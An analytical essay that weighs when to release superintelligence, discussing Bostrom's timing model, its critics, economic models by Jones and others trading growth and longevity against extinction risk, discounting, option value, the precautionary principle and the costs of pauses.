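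So far we have assumed that the society knows the risk. In another version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing it equals the risk at that time. The society can release early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it fails, rather than fixing a date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average release risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

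### The old, the young and the worse off

Age groups have conflicting interests that are lost in an average. Under the basic formula, someone with a life expectancy of ten years is better off with an immediate release at any risk up to 48%. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful release. If the release were delayed by ten years, that person would have about a 1% chance of dying first, but the release risk would fall by 13 percentage points.

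Many people think that benefits to the worse off matter more than equal benefits to others. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier release, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and the sick are less able to wait. He notes that people in poor countries, though younger on average, still have fewer years left than people in rich countries, so we shouldn't expect their lower average age to make them prefer a longer delay.

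The argument depends on whether old people count as worse off. They have fewer years ahead, but they have already had more life than the young. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. The best wait before release would then be significantly longer, because an early release would endanger the years that matter most to the young to give the old years that matter much less.

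Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as the years a ten-year-old would lose.

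### What existing people want

Bostrom leaves the interests of all possible future people for later work. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because attempts to pause can backfire, for example by driving development underground.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks readers will take the paper as an argument for racing ahead, while Bostrom can answer any critic by saying that he only worked out what one view implies. In the forum discussion, Bostrom accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly, but he defended studying one moral view at a time, since even a view he doesn't fully accept may be part of a better one. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the paper's title does mention existing people. But in the conclusion he states without qualification that surgery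 is the right analogy, and this is true only if we leave out everyone who might live later.

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out much of what existing people care about. Jan Kulveit argued in the forum discussion that it measures the length and quality of people's lives, but people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives in the paper. An old woman might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want to hurry for her sake, and he thinks these effects roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about generations not yet born, who can't offset his concern by wanting anything on his behalf.

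Even a modest concern of this kind would make the best wait much longer. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait then grows from eight months to eleven years. Including this concern is consistent with counting only existing people, as long as we count their hopes for humanity among their interests. It's unclear how many people would make this sacrifice. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing distant disasters. His critic replied that people can care more about the present without being indifferent to extinction.

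Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, people are far more averse to risk than the health economics estimates suggest.

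When Kulveit objected that the paper leaves no place for the patient's preferences, Bostrom answered that we can study the costs and benefits of an operation whoever makes the final decision. He added that the process that decides when to release superintelligence probably won't be the most legitimate one possible. His answer defends the cost-benefit analysis but not the comparison to surgery, because a patient is allowed to choose a risky operation on the grounds that the risk falls mainly on the patient. With superintelligence, an 80-year-old who would accept a high risk and a 25-year-old who would rather wait must undergo the same operation at the same time.

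### Killing most people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that we could more generally treat the release risk as the expected fraction of the population that would die. A 97% chance of killing everyone then gets the same score as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. A commenter found the second option obviously horrible and concluded that the first must be even worse. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the second to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. The same argument applies at the best release date in the running example, when the 18.6% risk gets the same score as the certain death of about 1.5 billion people.

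Bostrom replied that the now-or-never test shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue. Finally, even a lottery that gave everyone the same chance would have a very unequal outcome, with some people living for centuries and others dying immediately.

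The point about inequality does distinguish the two options, because if a release kills everyone or no one, nobody lives for centuries at the expense of someone who died. But the contrast between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing, because a developer who releases a dangerous system does more than allow progress. If we think that nobody may kill 1.5 billion people to extend the lives of the rest, we should also be reluctant to let anyone impose an 18.6% risk of death on the whole population without its consent. And if we think it is much worse for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die, we can't accept a score on which the only difference is the last few deaths.

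### Children born during the wait

If the society waits ten years, children born during the delay will make up roughly 15% of the population. Presentists ignore these children when planning the delay but count them at the release. The children had no claim to the delay, since most of them would not have existed without it, but by the release date they have as strong a claim as anyone not to die in a catastrophe.

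On the basic formula, the society would not keep putting off the release. If it has reason to wait three years today, it will have reason to wait only two more next year, even if people then have the same life expectancy. The threshold of 18.6% depends only on death rates and the speed of safety work, so the society reaches it on schedule as the risk falls, whoever is alive by then.

The threshold does change if the newcomers have a different death rate. Suppose on the planned date, half the population are older people with a death rate of 2.5% a year, and half are young people born since the plan was made, with a rate of 0.5%. If only the older people count, the society should release at a risk of 18.6%. If everyone then alive counts, the average death rate is 1.5% and the threshold falls to 11.9%, which takes more than another four years to reach. More children will be born during those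 years, and counting them could push the date back again.

Bostrom describes a related danger. If the people who control the release are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

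A society that counts only existing people therefore has a reason to bind its successors to an early release date, and its successors may have an equally good reason to break the commitment. The total view doesn't create this conflict, because it gives a life the same weight before and after it begins. Counting everyone who will be alive on the release date might avoid the conflict, but it would include people who don't exist yet, and each possible date would include a different group of children.

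## Economic models that trade growth and longer lives against extinction

Bostrom's timing formula leaves out everyone not yet born. Economists who model the same decision usually include them by adding up the well-being of whoever is alive at each date, but they give later well-being less weight. They also look first at income rather than lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for much faster growth. The figures below are from the working paper, a version of which was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

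### When to stop

In Jones's simple model, a society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by *g*, here 10%, and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. If the society uses the technology for *T* years, expected welfare is

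e^(−*δT*) × *N* × *u*(*c*) / *ρ*

where *N* is the number of people, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *u*(*c*) is the well-being from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death scored as zero. One more year of use is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The society should therefore stop when *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/*δ*.

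Jones puts *v* at about six for Americans today. US agencies value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, and consumption is about $40,000 a person. If the technology carries a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the society should use it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society should not use it at all, because *g*/*δ* is 5 and a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

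People have more to lose by dying as they get richer, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before. With a 1% yearly risk, Jones gets these results:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
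|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The big difference, between the first two rows, arises because well-being has an upper limit whenever risk aversion is above 1. If risk aversion is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*. Life today is then worth 6 and a life of unlimited wealth is worth 7, so risking extinction for unlimited wealth is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven. With log utility there is no limit, so a technology that made everyone infinitely rich would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who work on such questions assume a risk aversion above 1.

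The limit may not be fixed, however. Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) reports Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today could live better than one a thousand years ago, because there are now better medicines and other products to buy. If new inventions keep raising the limit, the model understates what growth is worth.

The result also depends on whose consumption we use. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. A society of such people would start using the technology even at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, and would accept a total risk of about 10%. Most of the world's population consumes less than half the American average, but the risk of extinction would be the same for everyone.

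### Why the size of the future cancels out

The rule for stopping includes neither the population *N* nor the discount rate *ρ*, so Jones's society makes the same choice whether there are eight billion people or Bostrom's 10^23, and whether or not it discounts the future. This is odd because, on the total view, a larger future seemed to make safety far more important than speed.

This is because Bostrom's society loses only a few years of a very long future by waiting, while in Jones's simple model a society that stops using the technology never grows again, which leaves every later generation poorer. In Jones's model, a larger future multiplies the loss from stopping by as much as the loss from extinction, so its size doesn't affect whether the society should stop.

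Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year whenever the technology is off, which seems a much better description of our situation than permanent stagnation. With nearly log utility, 10% growth while the technology is on and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the society never starts using it. Its descendants will become rich anyway, so the technology mostly helps people who live before then.

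### Longer lives and extra people

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year. The society either adopts the technology for good, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Welfare is the sum over time of

e^(−*ρt*) × *N*₀e^((*b* − *m*)*t*) × *u*(*c*)

where *b* is the yearly number of births per person and *m* is the death rate. Since *b* − *m* is the rate of population growth, the future in effect loses weight at the rate *ρ* − *b* + *m*. Population growth therefore works exactly like a lower discount rate. A planner who discounts at 3% while the population grows by 1% a year gives the future the same total weight as one who discounts at 2% with a constant population.

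Jones sets *ρ* − *b* at 1% and the death rate at 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
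| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the last two rows, unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk above its level with 10% growth, but halving the death rate raises it enormously. The limit on how good a year can be doesn't restrict the value of having more years. Halving the death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain alone justifies up to a one-in-four risk of losing everything, and the extra income accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

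Some of this gain goes to additional people, because with a fixed birth rate, more survivors means more births. Suppose *b* is 1%, which would keep the population constant without the technology, and *ρ* is 2%. If we count only people now alive, halving the death rate raises the discounted length of an average remaining life from 33 years to 40, which would justify a risk of about 17% instead of 25%. The other eight percentage points come from the additional people.

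The model values a year of life at $250,000 whether it goes to someone already alive or to someone who would otherwise never have existed, although that figure was meant to measure what living people would pay to avoid dying. If longer lives lead people to have fewer children, and the birth rate falls by the same half a percentage point as the death rate, the population grows no faster than before. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk then falls back from 29.0% to 4.9%, even though everyone still lives twice as long. Someone who cares mainly about existing people would reject that result.

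The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* makes the opposite change. It points out that a technology powerful enough to double lifespans could surely raise birth rates too, and more so if we count digital people. If the technology raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable extinction risk in the post's version of the model would rise from 30% to 52%. If the population grew as fast as the discount rate, the value of the future would become infinite, and the society should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

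To avoid this, the post gives each additional person less weight as the population grows. Using the logarithm of population cuts the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more steeply diminishing formula cuts it to 8%. These formulas resemble variable value views, so anyone who adopts them for a more cautious answer should check what else they imply about adding good and bad lives.

Jones anticipates the worry that his results depend on population growth. If the technology doubled lifespans while the number of births each year stayed the same, a utilitarian who didn't discount the future would still accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Large acceptable risks therefore don't depend on extra births, but this argument assumes that doubling the length of every later life is as good as doubling the number of people who live.

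### Never is not the only alternative

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk if the technology only makes people richer, but more if it also halves the death rate. With a risk aversion of 2, lowering *ρ* − *b* from 1% to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. When the technology also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

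One way to get −0.45% is to have no discounting and a birth rate of 0.45%. Without the technology, humanity then slowly dies out. The population shrinks by 0.55% a year, and there are about 182 future years of life for each person now alive, counting the lives of people not yet born. The technology nearly stops the decline, slowing it to 0.05% a year and raising the figure to 2,000 years. A planner who adds up years of life should therefore accept a 91% risk to get eleven times as many of them.

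This compares adopting the technology with never adopting it. Jones notes that delaying until the risk is lower may be better. We can add delay to his model using the release risks from the running example. Suppose risk aversion is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year during the wait, and a successful release makes consumption unlimited.

| Effect of success on the death rate | *ρ* − *b* | Acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at release |
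|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 7.1% | 25 years | 1.4% |
| Halved | 1% | 30.4% | 13 years | 5.3% |
| None | −0.45% | 3.1% | 39 years | 0.3% |
| Halved | −0.45% | 91.2% | 14 years | 4.6% |

In the second and fourth rows, an immediate release at 20% is better than none, but waiting more than a decade is better still. Between these rows, discounting less triples the acceptable risk but also makes the best wait slightly longer. A planner who cares about the distant future loses little by releasing the technology a few years later, although never releasing it would lose a great deal. Jones's high figures are therefore no reason to hurry if waiting makes the technology safer.

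Houlden studies pauses in a version where the danger lasts as long as the technology is in use. If the technology brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a six-month pause that cuts that risk by a twentieth or a tenth lowers the value of the future by as much as about 0.4% or raises it by as much as 3.3%. The pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut.

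Houlden also looked for the best length of pause and originally found that many societies shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error that had made the code settle on plans that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected results include some pauses that were missing from the original ones, so we shouldn't rely on the earlier finding.

### A much more cautious model

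Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions from similar assumptions. In their main case, AI takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. They find that society should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The maximum is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

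Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from how life is valued. The model behind the 0.28% figure sets well-being at zero when consumption is just enough to survive on, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. It seems very unlikely that people value their lives as highly as the 0.28% figure requires, since few behave as if they would give up nearly everything they own to avoid a small risk of death.

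Unlike these models and Bostrom's score, Growiec and Prettner distinguish one person's death from everyone's, which gives a better reason for caution. They cite work suggesting that evolution should have made us more averse to shared risks than to individual ones, since a population can make up for scattered deaths by having children. That would explain why everyone dying seems so different from one person dying, but we would still need a moral argument for treating them differently.

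Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of the technology as given and asks how much to spend on safety. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending could remove half of it. Under these assumptions, even a society that gives no weight to future generations should spend 15.8% of its income each year on reducing the risk. If it also counts one future generation, as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the recommended spending for a society that gives no weight to future generations averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of cases because the risk was very small or too hard to reduce.

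### Should later well-being count for less?

Growiec and Prettner also consider a technology that is certain to cause extinction, but only at a later date. In their main case, society should accept it if extinction is at least 196 years away, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after that has only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit objected to giving a person's well-being less weight merely because it comes later. They accepted discounting money, since a dollar invested today can buy more later. If well-being is discounted at 3% a year, one death today matters as much as about 7,000 deaths in three centuries' time. A society could then justify rushing out a technology that saves one life now, even if a flaw in it kills thousands of people three centuries later. To show how strange this would seem to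 those later people, Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert.

Defenders of discounting usually appeal to a factor that correlates with time. Cowen and Parfit replied that we should count that factor directly, because a fixed yearly percentage measures it badly.

**Later people may not exist.** *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on a model by the economist Olivier Blanchard in which the chance of dying is enough to make people discount their own future at a constant rate. The chance of extinction can have the same effect on how we discount humanity's future. This is a good reason to discount, but it concerns whether later people will exist, not how much their lives matter, and it supports only a low rate. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, one death today would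 count as much as about 1.3 deaths three centuries from now, not 7,000. An individual's much higher chance of dying doesn't justify a planner discounting everyone's future, because other people will still be alive.

Later people will be richer, so an extra dollar will probably do them less good. Jones's models already include this effect through risk aversion, so discounting well-being for the same reason would count it twice. Houlden justifies a discount rate of 2% to 4% by citing the rates the American and British governments use. Those rates apply to costs and benefits in money and partly reflect expected growth, so they are probably too high for well-being.

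**One argument for discounting is that we would otherwise have to sacrifice too much.** If investment makes every later generation richer, maximising an undiscounted sum of welfare may require people today to save nearly all their income. Kenneth Arrow concluded that morality must let each generation favour itself to some extent. Cowen and Parfit agreed that there are limits to what we can ask of one generation, but a limit on sacrifice doesn't make a later death less bad. Such a limit may allow people today to keep their income without allowing them to bury dangerous waste.

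**The sums may be infinite.** If humanity might last forever, an undiscounted total can be infinite whatever we do. Several of Growiec and Prettner's comparisons break down at low discount rates for a similar reason. We need some way of comparing such futures, but even a very small hazard of extinction makes many of these totals finite, so the problem does not support a discount rate as high as 3%.

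**People discount their own futures.** A government might think it should respect that impatience. But someone who prefers a pleasure today to a slightly greater one next year bears the loss personally. In a decision about extinction or a delayed flaw, much of the harm falls on other people, who have no say in the discount rate.

The best defence of discounting future well-being is probably that we have special obligations to people close to us, such as our children and fellow citizens. This could justify giving extra weight to people who would die while a society waits, but it doesn't justify a discount rate that compounds forever. Someone born in 300 years is no closer to us than someone born in 400, yet a 3% rate gives the first about nineteen times the weight of the second. A planner who wants to favour the living could count their well-being double and weight everyone born later equally.

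## Irreversible losses from haste and from delay

The timing models mostly assume that a society knows its release risk and how fast safety work will lower it. A real society would be unsure about both and would learn more over time. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the technology safer, because the society may discover that it shouldn't release the technology at all. If it has already released the technology, that discovery may come too late.

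### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers made this idea precise. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that we should be more cautious about projects that permanently damage the environment if we are unsure how costly the damage will be. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners leave the trees standing, they can still build the road in ten years, but if they build it now, they can't get the old forest back.

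A choice is irreversible if we can't return to our earlier position after making it. A choice that we can still change has option value, the extra worth of leaving later choices open until we know more.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that a new technology is harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 100. Waiting one period will reveal whether it is safe.

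| Choice | If safe (85%) | If harmful (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is much better than either releasing now or never releasing. A society that saw only the last two choices would release now, since that is better than never releasing. By waiting, it gives up one period's benefit if the technology is safe and avoids the loss of 100 if it isn't. Waiting and releasing now are equally good when the chance of harm is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Above that, the society should wait.

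All of this holds even for planners who are neutral about risk. Henry proved that such planners will make irreversible choices too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their expected values. In the example, such a planner would release now, valuing that at 2 and a release one period later at −6.5, because one period of benefit isn't enough to justify a 15% chance of losing 100. The planner's mistake is to assume that the society will learn nothing by next period. In fact it will have learned whether the technology is safe, and would release it only if it is.

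*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two common measures of this advantage. Environmental economists use "quasi-option value", the value of the information to a society that waits. In the example it is 8.5, because a society that waited and learned nothing would never release the technology. Economists who study business investment measure how much better off a society is for being able to wait. Here that is 6.5, the difference between 8.5 and 2, which is also the most the society should be willing to pay to be able to wait.

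But delay gains nothing if we can't resolve our ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. Suppose that while it waits, the society runs a test that always passes safe technologies but misses some harmful ones. Waiting is then better than releasing the technology now only if the test catches at least 57% of harmful technologies.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds a second way delay can help, which is that the action itself may improve. In the running example, waiting helps because safety work lowers the release risk. In the two-period example, the technology stays just as dangerous, and all the gain comes from the society's willingness to reject it.

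### When waiting also costs something permanent

Parisian drivers would have lost some time if their ring road had been built a few years later, but a similar delay to a transformative technology could lead to many deaths, and those losses are permanent too.

Suppose that in the two-period example, some people whom an immediate release would have saved die during the wait. We count their deaths as an expected loss of 7, in addition to the period's missed benefit of 10. This reduces the value of waiting to 1.5, so releasing immediately is slightly better. Never releasing is worse than either, because the same people die and nobody ever benefits. The society should now wait only if the chance of harm is above 15.5%, compared with 9.1% before we counted these deaths.

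So we can't settle the matter by pointing out that a failed release is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. He suggests that people who call a loss irreversible might mean either that an act destroys option value or that we lose something distinctive with no real substitute, such as a species.

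Deaths during a wait are irreversible mainly in this second sense. We regret them because we know what we are losing, not because we might later learn something that makes us wish we had kept our options open. A release that causes extinction is irreversible in both senses, which may be why the word seems to fit it better, but deaths during a wait are just as permanent for the people who die.

### For whom the loss is irreversible

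On a narrow person-affecting view, if someone dies waiting for a technology, creating a new person can't make up for the death. Benefits to other people who exist anyway might still outweigh it.

On the total view, an equally good extra life can make up for a lost one. If the wait also postpones the end of human history, the extra lives may cancel the loss of 7 and make waiting worth 8.5 again. Extra lives cannot make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to live them.

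The two views also differ on how great a loss a failed release would be. Suppose the right figure is 100 if we count only people now alive, and 10,000 if we also count the generations who might have followed. With the larger figure, the society should wait if the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. Adding the loss of 7 raises this threshold only to 0.17%. The deaths that decide the question on the narrow view therefore make hardly any difference on the total view, even if no later lives make up for them.

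The total view isn't always the more cautious one, though. As in Jones's simple model, a larger future also multiplies the loss if humanity never gets the technology.

### Adopting a technology gradually

The 1974 argument works best for all-or-nothing choices. Many technologies spread through an economy piece by piece, so a society can also choose how quickly to adopt them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this choice for technologies like generative AI, which could speed up productivity growth in many sectors but which people might misuse. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

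A simple calculation helps explain the slow start to adoption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is harmful, and that if it is, there is a 30% chance each year that clear evidence of the harm will appear. After five years without such evidence, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 4%, and after ten years to 0.7%. Sectors where a failure would do little lasting damage can adopt it at once, while those where a failure would be disastrous should wait until the risk is much lower.

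Acemoglu and Lensman also find, surprisingly, that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

Suppose that adopting a technology this year is worth 10 if it is safe. If it is harmful, society will be stuck with it and suffer damage of 5 a year forever, which adds up to 100 at a discount rate of 5%. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe. With a 7% chance of harm, adopting now has an expected gain of 9.3 and an expected loss of 7, so society should adopt. But if productivity and damage both grow by 2.5% a year, the damage adds up to 200 and the expected loss doubles to 14, so society should wait. Faster growth also makes a safe technology more valuable, but most of the extra value comes in later years, and society will get it even if it waits.

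This is a good reason not to treat a technology's promise as an argument for developing it quickly. The reason applies less clearly to extinction, which would be a total loss however productive the technology was.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms adopt new technologies inefficiently when they don't bear all of the damage. A firm has too little reason to wait if it keeps the profits while others bear some of the harm.

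### Learning by using the technology

In these examples, evidence arrives simply because time passes. But we often learn what a technology does only by using it, and then a society that waits may learn nothing from the delay.

Suppose that in the two-period example, the society learns nothing by waiting but can release the technology to a tenth of the population. If the technology is safe, the trial brings a benefit of 1 in the first period, and a general release brings 10 in the second. If it is harmful, the trial causes a loss of 10 and the society stops there. The trial is worth about 7.9, far more than releasing the technology to everyone or keeping it from everyone, so the cautious choice in this case involves some early use.

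This depends on the damage staying within the trial. If a failed trial would do as much harm as a failed general release, running the trial is worth about −5.7, which is worse than never releasing the technology. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier studies the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and shows that the usual reason for delay can then disappear.

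People have sometimes learned of a technology's harms only by using it. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* mentions two inventions by Thomas Midgley, a petrol additive containing lead and the refrigerant Freon. Both were very useful, but the additive caused lead poisoning and Freon released chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned them. The bans came too late for people already poisoned by the lead, but humanity survived and could learn from the harm and act on it.

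After extinction there would be nobody left to learn from the failure. The argument that we learn about a technology by using it therefore supports releasing technologies whose failures we can survive, but gives little support to releasing one that might kill everyone. Most of the disagreement is about the cases in between. A society might hope to learn about a very powerful system by using weaker ones, and Bostrom warns that a pause could deprive the world of the chance to adapt to those weaker systems. How much this matters depends on whether they show the same dangers as the powerful one.

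### The precautionary principle

Many people would respond to this uncertainty by appealing to the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is hard to dispute but gives little guidance, since it doesn't specify how much we should give up for a given gain in safety.

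A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Sunstein objects that this principle can forbid both action and inaction, because both can carry serious risks. In the running example, it forbids an immediate release because of the risk of catastrophe, but also seems to forbid a ten-year wait because of the deaths.

A government that bans a release is doing something, so the principle would apply to the ban even if it covered only what we do and not what we fail to do.

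We could instead limit the principle to losses that are irreversible for humanity as a whole. It would then exclude deaths during the wait and give the society a strong reason to delay. But other dangers could cause extinction during the wait, so even this version needs a way to compare a large risk from releasing with a small risk from not releasing. Choosing the option with the better worst case doesn't work either, because extinction is the worst case for both. If we compare probabilities, we are doing what the timing models do, and the principle no longer adds much.

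It might still be useful as a rule about evidence. The Oman Observer article accepts that a pause may be advisable, but argues that our fears should rest on more than speculation, because a pause delays benefits. That is reasonable for most technologies, but if one might cause extinction, nobody can have already seen that harm, so we have to rely on tests, theory and smaller failures. Refusing to act on such evidence would mean assuming that the technology was safe.

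### What haste and caution can each lose

Extinction is the worst result of haste, but releasing a technology too early could also leave humanity with bad institutions for a very long time. A government or company that gained control of a powerful technology early could use it to stay in power. Tyrannies have often ended because the ruler died or soldiers refused to obey orders, and a technology that extended lives and automated enforcement could make both less likely. Haste also leaves a society less time to learn about a technology before releasing it.

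Caution has its own permanent losses, and the table sets the main ones beside those of haste.

| Possible loss | Comes from | Can people now alive recover from it? | Can humanity recover from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after a failed release | Haste | No | No |
| Lasting bad institutions | Haste, or harsh enforcement of a ban | Only if the institutions fall in their lifetimes | Yes, if the institutions ever fall |
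| Deaths during the wait | Caution | No | On the total view, if enough good extra lives follow |
| Economic stagnation | Caution | Partly | Yes, if growth resumes |
| Extinction from another danger during the wait | Caution | No | No |
| A ban that lasts a century | Caution | Hardly anyone would live to see it end | Yes |

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. In several of them, society delays AI without gaining the safety it wanted. Work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift work to the military, which is less open and more interested in destructive uses. Complying with regulation could become a formality. And if hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when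 it ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress.

Other items on the list concern what people would be willing to do later. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when it would help. If nobody heeded the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who had given them. A pause could cause a recession, and people who saw the world as a fight over limited resources might become more hostile to each other. Countries that had agreed to pause might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.

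These are all plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and some could happen without a pause. Governments already compete over AI, for example, so only an increase in that competition would count against a pause. He also grants that a failed campaign might do some good, perhaps by attracting more money for safety work.

For a rough estimate, suppose the ten-year wait in the running example either cuts the risk from 20% to 7% or allows a careless developer to release the technology at a risk of 40%. Leaving other dangers aside, waiting still improves humanity's chances unless the probability of the careless release is above about 39%. That is a high threshold, but someone who expected a ban to be very hard to enforce could reasonably think the probability exceeds it.

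### A temporary ban that becomes permanent

The last item on Bostrom's list is a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban or that governments keep extending. This could happen without anyone planning it, since officials who extend the moratorium won't lose office over a disaster that didn't happen.

The harm from such a ban would depend on how long it lasted and whose losses we count. Suppose a ten-year pause turned into a hundred-year ban. If safety work continued at the same rate and the background risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving the ban and releasing the technology successfully, compared with 80% for an immediate release. The ban would have to last more than 220 years before humanity's chances fell below 80%. But almost everyone now alive would die before even a hundred-year ban ended, so for them it would be no different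 from a permanent one.

The calculation also assumes that researchers can keep making the technology safer during the ban. If the ban stopped their work too, the release risk would still be 20% after a century of delay.

A permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. If it were as bad as extinction, a 13% chance that a ten-year pause would never end would be enough to cancel the pause's advantage. Treating the two as equally bad probably overstates the danger, because people could go on living good lives under the ban and, unlike extinction, it would last only if every later generation chose to keep it.

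### Limits on pace in current bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, as the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

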